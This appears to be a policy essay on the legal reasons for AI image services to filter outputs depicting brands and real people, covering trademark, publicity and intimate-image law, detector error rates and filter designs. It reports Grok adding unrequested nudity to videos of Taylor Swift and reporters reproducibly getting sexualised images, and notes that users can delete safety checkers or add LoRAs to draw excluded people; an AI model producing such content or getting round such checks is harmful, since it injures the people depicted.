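In its service terms, OpenAI promises to cover some business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, but it excludes trademark claims that arise from the customer's use of the output "in trade or commerce". A tarnishment claim requires use in commerce, so the exclusion would apply to nearly all of them. A drinks company that used a generated picture of a rival's mascot in an advertisement would have to pay for its own defence. The exclusion is reasonable in one respect, because whether a logo infringes depends heavily on how the customer uses it, and OpenAI cannot see that use when its model generates the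 picture.

Written rules are weak evidence of what a service produces. When Grok Imagine made topless videos of Taylor Swift in 2025, xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test of the company's safeguards using prompts designed to break its rules. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 pictures violated the rules. A check on the prompt would have caught 77% of those, and a check on the images 87%. Both checks together would have caught 96%, leaving 27 pictures.

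A slower "thinking" mode rewrites many harmful requests into safe ones, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules. The two checks caught 87.5% of those, a smaller share than in the other mode. In both modes, about 99% of all pictures were either harmless or blocked. These results combine every category of forbidden content, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people. The test could not have counted damage to a brand, because OpenAI's rules do not treat it as a violation.

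## What the legal limits imply for output filters

A photorealistic picture of Mara Quill, an invented action star, holding a bottle of perfume does no legal harm if a fan keeps it on a phone. If a shop uses the same picture to sell perfume without her consent, the shop owes her money. An output filter runs before either happens and has only the prompt and the picture. It can't determine from these who will use the picture, whether they will sell anything with it, or whether Quill agreed.

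Bariach and colleagues point out that some pictures, such as nudes, can harm the person shown no matter who sees them, while the harm from others depends on context. A fake photograph of Donald Trump under arrest means little to a viewer who knows nothing about his trial. Bariach and colleagues suggest that an AI model could describe each picture's context to a filter. That might help the filter recognise a political scene, but it still could not predict whether the user will post the picture as satire or put it on a T-shirt.

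The new European ban on non-consensual sexual images suits output filters unusually well because it applies when an image is generated, whatever the user does with it later. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", unless the person has explicitly agreed to "that generation or manipulation". A filter cannot tell whether the person agreed. But few people who have agreed to appear in such pictures are likely to need a general-purpose service to make them, so a provider that assumes there was no consent will seldom be wrong.

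### Which pictures the law gives a reason to block

The table rates how strong a provider's legal reason is for blocking each kind of picture. The ratings assume a photorealistic result from a general-purpose hosted service and mostly reflect American law. They are judgments, and a specific complaint or an advertisement for the service could change any of them.

| Subject | Scene | Reason to block | Main source of the risk | Lawful speech lost |
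|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | Sexual | Weak | Tarnishment, if someone sells goods under the image | Some: crude parody |
| Brand | Violent | Very weak | Tarnishment, with specific proof of harm | High: attacks on a company's safety record |
| Brand | Political | Very weak | Confusion over endorsement | High: criticism of companies |
| Brand | Advertising | Moderate | Infringement, if buyers are confused | Moderate: comparative advertising and the brand's own |
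| Public figure | Sexual | Strong | EU ban; American intimate-image laws | Low: a little crude satire |
| Public figure | Violent | Weak | Defamation, if viewers believe it; the ELVIS Act in Tennessee | High: satire about war or policing |
| Public figure | Political | Weak | Defamation; election laws of doubtful validity | Very high: ordinary political satire |
| Public figure | Advertising | Moderate | Right of publicity | Low: mock advertisements |
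| Private person | Sexual | Strong | EU ban; American intimate-image laws | Almost none |
| Private person | Violent | Moderate | Defamation, which requires only negligence | Low |
| Private person | Political | Weak | Defamation or false light | Moderate: comment on people in the news |
| Private person | Advertising | Moderate | Right of publicity | Low: advertisements for one's own business |
| Dead celebrity | Sexual | Uncertain | Heirs' publicity rights, if someone sells it | Low |
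| Dead celebrity | Violent | Very weak | Heirs' publicity rights, if it appears on goods | High: history and drama |
| Dead celebrity | Political | Very weak | Heirs' publicity rights, if it appears on goods | High: history, teaching and satire |
| Dead celebrity | Advertising | Moderate | Heirs' publicity rights, in about half the states | Low |

Sexual pictures of living people are the only category where the provider has a strong reason to block and blocking would suppress little lawful speech. A rule against them is also the easiest to apply, because a filter can recognise nudity in the picture itself. The law against fake endorsements is clear, but a rule against them is harder to apply because a mock advertisement and a real one may be identical until somebody publishes them. The provider also has only a moderate reason to block fake endorsements, because the advertiser is the obvious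 party to sue.

Trademark tarnishment and the right of publicity provide few of the strong reasons to filter outputs. Tarnishment gives a provider little reason to block a picture of an armed Ronald McDonald, and blocking every such picture would also block one meant to illustrate an article about violence in fast-food restaurants. The right of publicity matters mainly in advertising. It is also often the only claim available when the person depicted is dead, because American defamation law protects only the living, and it is unclear whether intimate-image laws that depend on a person's consent apply after death.

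### How many harmless pictures a detector flags

Even a company that wanted to block every famous mark and face would have trouble finding them. Hoag and colleagues at Sony tested their automatic detector on 6,885 pictures that contained the intended character, celebrity or logo and 7,924 that did not. The detector was right 67.7% of the time and had an F1 score of 71.3%.

Call the number of protected pictures that it correctly flagged *h*, for hits, and the number of false alarms *f*. The correct answers are the hits plus the clean pictures it left alone:

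(*h* + 7,924 − *f*) / 14,809 = 0.677, so *h* − *f* ≈ 2,102

The F1 score is twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus the false alarms and the misses. The misses are 6,885 − *h*, which gives:

2*h* / (*h* + *f* + 6,885) = 0.713

Replacing *f* with *h* − 2,102 and solving gives about 5,942 hits and 3,840 false alarms. The detector therefore caught 86% of the 6,885 protected pictures and wrongly flagged 48% of the 7,924 others. Rounding in the published scores could move either rate by less than a percentage point.

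Suppose, for illustration, that a service generates 100,000 pictures and that 5% of them show a protected mark or face.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a protected mark or face | 4,300 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Does not | 46,000 | 49,000 | 95,000 |

Only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The detector looked better on the test set because nearly half of those pictures were protected, whereas here only one in twenty is. Checking all the flags by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 140 hours.

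The detector would probably wrongly flag a much smaller share of clean pictures in real use, because the test's negatives were unusually hard. The researchers asked an image model for a named subject, or searched the web for it, and used the results that did not show it as negatives. A request for an obscure video-game hero, for example, may well produce a different armoured hero who also looks like a game character. Users' pictures of kitchens and sunsets would mostly be much easier to clear. Some negatives may also have shown a different protected subject, in which case the detector was right to flag them. For 78 of the 201 subjects, the test contained only negatives.

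With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same detector would flag only 950 clean pictures, and more than four-fifths of its flags would be correct. That would solve the recognition problem, but most of the flagged pictures would still be lawful pictures of famous things. If one in a hundred of the 5,000 protected pictures would lead to a valid claim, the improved detector would catch about 43 of those 50 among more than 5,000 flags.

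### Designs for a filter

#### Name blocklists

A name blocklist blocks any prompt that contains a listed name. It is cheap and lowers the risk from users who openly ask for a depiction of a celebrity endorsing something. It also makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the provider uses famous names to attract customers.

Hoag and colleagues found that the services refused prompts about the most famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less famous ones, although they had expected blocklists to concentrate on the most famous. Adding a long description to a prompt that named the subject did not make it more likely to pass the filters. Descriptions without a name usually passed more often, though one of Amazon's models refused 42% of 60-word descriptions, compared with 29% of 30-word ones.

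A filter that blocks a list of names can miss unlawful outputs and block lawful ones. Samsung had to defend against Vanna White's claim over a robot that did not carry her name. Blocking "Coca-Cola" would stop the company's own marketing staff from using the name, as well as a doctor who wanted a poster about sugar.

#### Output classifiers

A classifier that checks the finished output can catch content that nobody requested, such as a stray watermark or the nudity that Grok added to its videos of Taylor Swift. Such content is the hardest for a provider to blame on the user, so the classifier removes some of the provider's most serious risk.

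*AMCR* (2025), a paper on copyright risks in image models, points out that most current methods compare whole images. These methods can miss a small mark, such as a logo in one corner, because it has little effect on the average. A better classifier would check parts of the picture separately.

A filter that recognises a particular person's face may require biometric data, as Bariach and colleagues note. A company that built a database of celebrities' faces to protect them from misuse might need their written consent under Illinois's biometric privacy law. A nudity classifier avoids most of this risk because it doesn't have to identify anyone.

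#### Rules that depend on the scene

A service can instead filter on the combination of subject and scene. It might draw a senator at a rally but refuse to draw the same senator naked. This design follows the table more closely than a blocklist does, and it gives the best protection against liability under intimate-image laws.

European law now expects something similar. The EU ban on AI nudification apps applies to a provider if sexual images are the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards that providers can use. Nine reporters showed that the result was reproducible with Grok by getting sexualised or humiliating pictures in most of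 their attempts, which is stronger evidence than a single failure that nobody can repeat. However, some of those pictures may not have been explicit enough for the ban.

The service still has to decide whether the person depicted is real. It can safely assume so when a user uploads a photograph and asks it to remove the clothes. A nude generated from a written description is harder to judge, because the face may resemble a real woman whom neither the user nor the company has heard of.

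The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises police on Britain's new offences. These offences concern purpose-built tools, so they give a company with a general-purpose model less reason to adopt a scene rule.

#### Consent registers and opt-outs

A consent register records who has agreed to appear in generated pictures and on what terms. It mainly lowers the risk of publicity claims, since consent defeats them and New York requires it in writing. The European standard for sexual pictures is much stricter. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", so a box ticked at sign-up would probably not be enough.

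An opt-out lets the model draw anyone who hasn't objected. Failing to object does not count as consent under either set of rules, so an opt-out gives little legal protection before someone complains, though it can prevent a repeat. It also helps a senator with a staff more than a student, who is unlikely to look for the opt-out form until a classmate has already made a picture of them.

#### Labels

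Labels reduce the risks that depend on deception, including defamation, false light and false endorsement. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Ożóg and colleagues discuss, arose after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

A label helps a victim of a sexual deepfake much less, and a disclaimer is no defence under New York's law on such images. A disclaimer also doesn't defeat a tarnishment claim, which requires no deception, though the Ninth Circuit thought people were less likely to think less of a brand because of an obvious parody.

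Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks required by the EU's AI Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Viewers learn nothing from the machine-readable marks unless the site where the picture appears reads them and displays a notice.

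#### Notice and takedown

A moderator reviewing a posted picture has much of the information that a filter lacks. The caption may show that it is a joke, the account may belong to a shop, and the person depicted can say that they never consented. Removing the picture lowers a site's risk of liability, including under the American rule that gives sites 48 hours to take down intimate images. The FTC (2026) accepts complaints about sites that offer no way to request removal. *Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Ofcom opened a consultation in November on how sites in Britain should meet a similar 48-hour duty.

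The rules often work less well in practice than on paper. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people whose intimate images others had shared or threatened to share. They describe the sites' reporting systems as hostile, opaque and ineffective. A sample of 13 is too small to show how common such failures are, but a recent case at Meta shows how one can happen.

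InternetUA's *Правила не працюють* (2026) describes an AI-generated video on Instagram in which a woman adjusted her dress and her underwear was visible in a few frames. Two users, including a friend of hers, reported it, but Meta left it up. Meta said it had no confirmation that the woman was a real person, and that a report from her would have counted as evidence that she had not consented. She had already closed her account. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ordered Meta to remove the video.

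Takedown also comes too late for anyone harmed when the picture is made, and it cannot remove a picture that the user keeps private. It works best for the cases that a filter handles worst, such as a fake advertisement or a political video presented as real.

### When knowledge creates liability

A company that checks its model's outputs learns what its customers are doing. In some areas of law, that knowledge can make it liable for their actions, so not checking might seem safer.

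The Supreme Court largely removed this worry for copyright in March 2026. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, it ruled for an internet provider that had kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributory infringement only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it had not encouraged piracy. An AI provider's copyright filter should likewise help show that the provider does not encourage infringement.

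Trademark law still follows the 1982 test, under which a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, expect the Cox ruling to weaken that test, because the Court had earlier described the trademark standard as narrower than copyright's. For now, judges disagree about how much a company must know. The Second Circuit required knowledge of specific listings when Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit jewellery. In flea market cases, courts have sometimes accepted general knowledge that many stallholders sold fakes.

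Suppose a provider's logs show that one customer has made 300 labels for sex toys featuring Captain Zap, a cola mascot. The mascot's owner complains about that customer by name, and the provider does nothing. The logs would help the owner prove its case, but switching them off would not be safe, because courts treat deliberately looking away as a form of knowledge. The riskiest design detects the mascot, records the detection and releases the picture anyway. Bernstein and colleagues advise companies to respond promptly to specific notices and keep records of how they enforce their policies. The 1982 test comes from an infringement case, so the owner would still have to persuade a court to apply it to tarnishment.

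Publicity law raises the same problem in California, where the statute requires a knowing use. If a system identified Mara Quill's face and let the picture through, she would have evidence of knowledge that is otherwise hard to find.

Knowledge matters less for money damages in a tarnishment case, because the trademark owner must prove intent to harm the mark's reputation. Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster are testing this requirement in a suit against OpenAI that includes a dilution claim. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they allege wilfulness because OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of their trademarks and was aware that ChatGPT falsely attributed text to them. This argument looks weak for tarnishment, since OpenAI could know about the errors without intending to harm the marks' reputation.

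A company faces more legal risk from how it designs and advertises its product than from what it learns from a filter. In a 2026 patent case that Bernstein and colleagues discuss, the Supreme Court said encouragement can be implicit if it is clear and affirmative. A plaintiff might cite a preset named "Spicy" that undresses celebrities as implicit encouragement, although the patent case did not concern publicity rights.

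### Hosted and downloadable models

Output filters work better on a hosted service. The provider can add a name to a blocklist after a complaint, suspend a customer and test whether a new rule works. A developer that releases a model for download can't do any of this for copies users already have.

Users can also train a downloaded model to depict people its developer left out. Bariach and colleagues describe small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that let a model draw a person who was not in its training data. The website Civitai has distributed customised models under tags such as "Celebrity". Leaving people out of the training data therefore gives incomplete protection, and a site that shares add-ons is a better target for a takedown request than the original developer. The same problem can arise on a hosted service that lets customers train the model on their own photographs.

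Offering a model for download has mixed legal consequences for its developer. The "knows or has reason to know" test is awkward to apply because the developer does not keep supplying a customer who has already downloaded the model. The developer also receives no prompts and keeps no incriminating logs. But the British judge in Getty's case held Stability responsible for watermarks from downloaded models as well as hosted ones, because the company had chosen the training data. And if a model readily makes sexual images of real people once a user deletes its safety checker, a European regulator could argue that the result was foreseeable. It is not yet clear how regulators will apply the ban to such models.

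Lee and colleagues considered a rule that would treat the model as a tool like Photoshop and make only users liable for copyright infringement in outputs. They objected that this could be unfair to a user whose picture copies something from the training data through no fault of their own. The same objection applies when a model adds a logo the user didn't request. The developer of a downloadable model can prevent that only before release.

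### Blocking more than the law requires

Supporters of stricter filters can fairly say that the law is a poor measure of harm. The Oversight Board made this argument on behalf of ordinary people in its decision on the Instagram video. It recommended that Meta treat sexualised deepfakes as non-consensual by default and make them easier to report (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). American law would probably allow a picture of someone in underwear, but a provider that refused to make one from a stranger's photograph would prevent a real injury while barely restricting public debate.

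Malarz and colleagues make a related argument for brands, noting that companies may object to how others portray their products even when they have not paid for the placement. This explains why brand owners want filters, but it does not oblige others to follow a company's image policy, and newspapers and film-makers often upset companies.

Ożóg and colleagues make a more modest proposal. They separate whether an output is illegal from whether the model should have made the association at all, and would remove brands only where the user had no need for one. Reed Smith similarly recommends that chatbots suppress or flag another company's name unless they can link it to a verified source. For image models, the equivalent is a rule against adding a real logo or a recognisable person that nobody requested. This rule would remove the German car's badge from a generated crash but still let users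 ask for a BMW, so it would offer more protection relative to the speech it restricts than most filters do.

Ożóg and colleagues warn that a broader rule, refusing every prompt that might lead to a brand, would also suppress useful general information. In *Cox*, the US government told the Supreme Court that making internet providers liable for accounts they knew were almost certain to infringe would give them "a powerful incentive to err on the side of termination". Image providers have a similar incentive to refuse too much, because they earn little from any one picture and could lose a lot in a lawsuit. Graham Smith (2025), in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, argues that when the state requires companies to detect and block content automatically, the rules engage users' right to free expression and must be clear and certain. He was writing about social networks, but a vague duty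 on image models to prevent "harmful" depictions would also lack that clarity and certainty.

A private company may refuse any request it likes, so voluntary overblocking is not censorship in the constitutional sense. But it can have much the same effect if the few services most people use all adopt the same rule. The free-speech group FIRE fears that a takedown system would let critics' opponents block criticism. A filter can be worse in one respect, because the picture is never made and nobody can appeal to have it restored.

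Letting people control their own images is most dangerous when those people are politicians. A senator has good reason to prevent a fake nude of himself or a realistic video that misstates the date of an election, but he also has an interest in preventing a picture of himself as a puppet of the oil industry. A service that refuses every depiction made without the subject's consent would block all three, including the puppet picture, which is the kind of speech that American courts protect most strongly. To allow such pictures, a provider has to limit its refusals to sexual depictions and fakes that viewers are likely to mistake for real events, and accept that some people will appear in pictures they hate.
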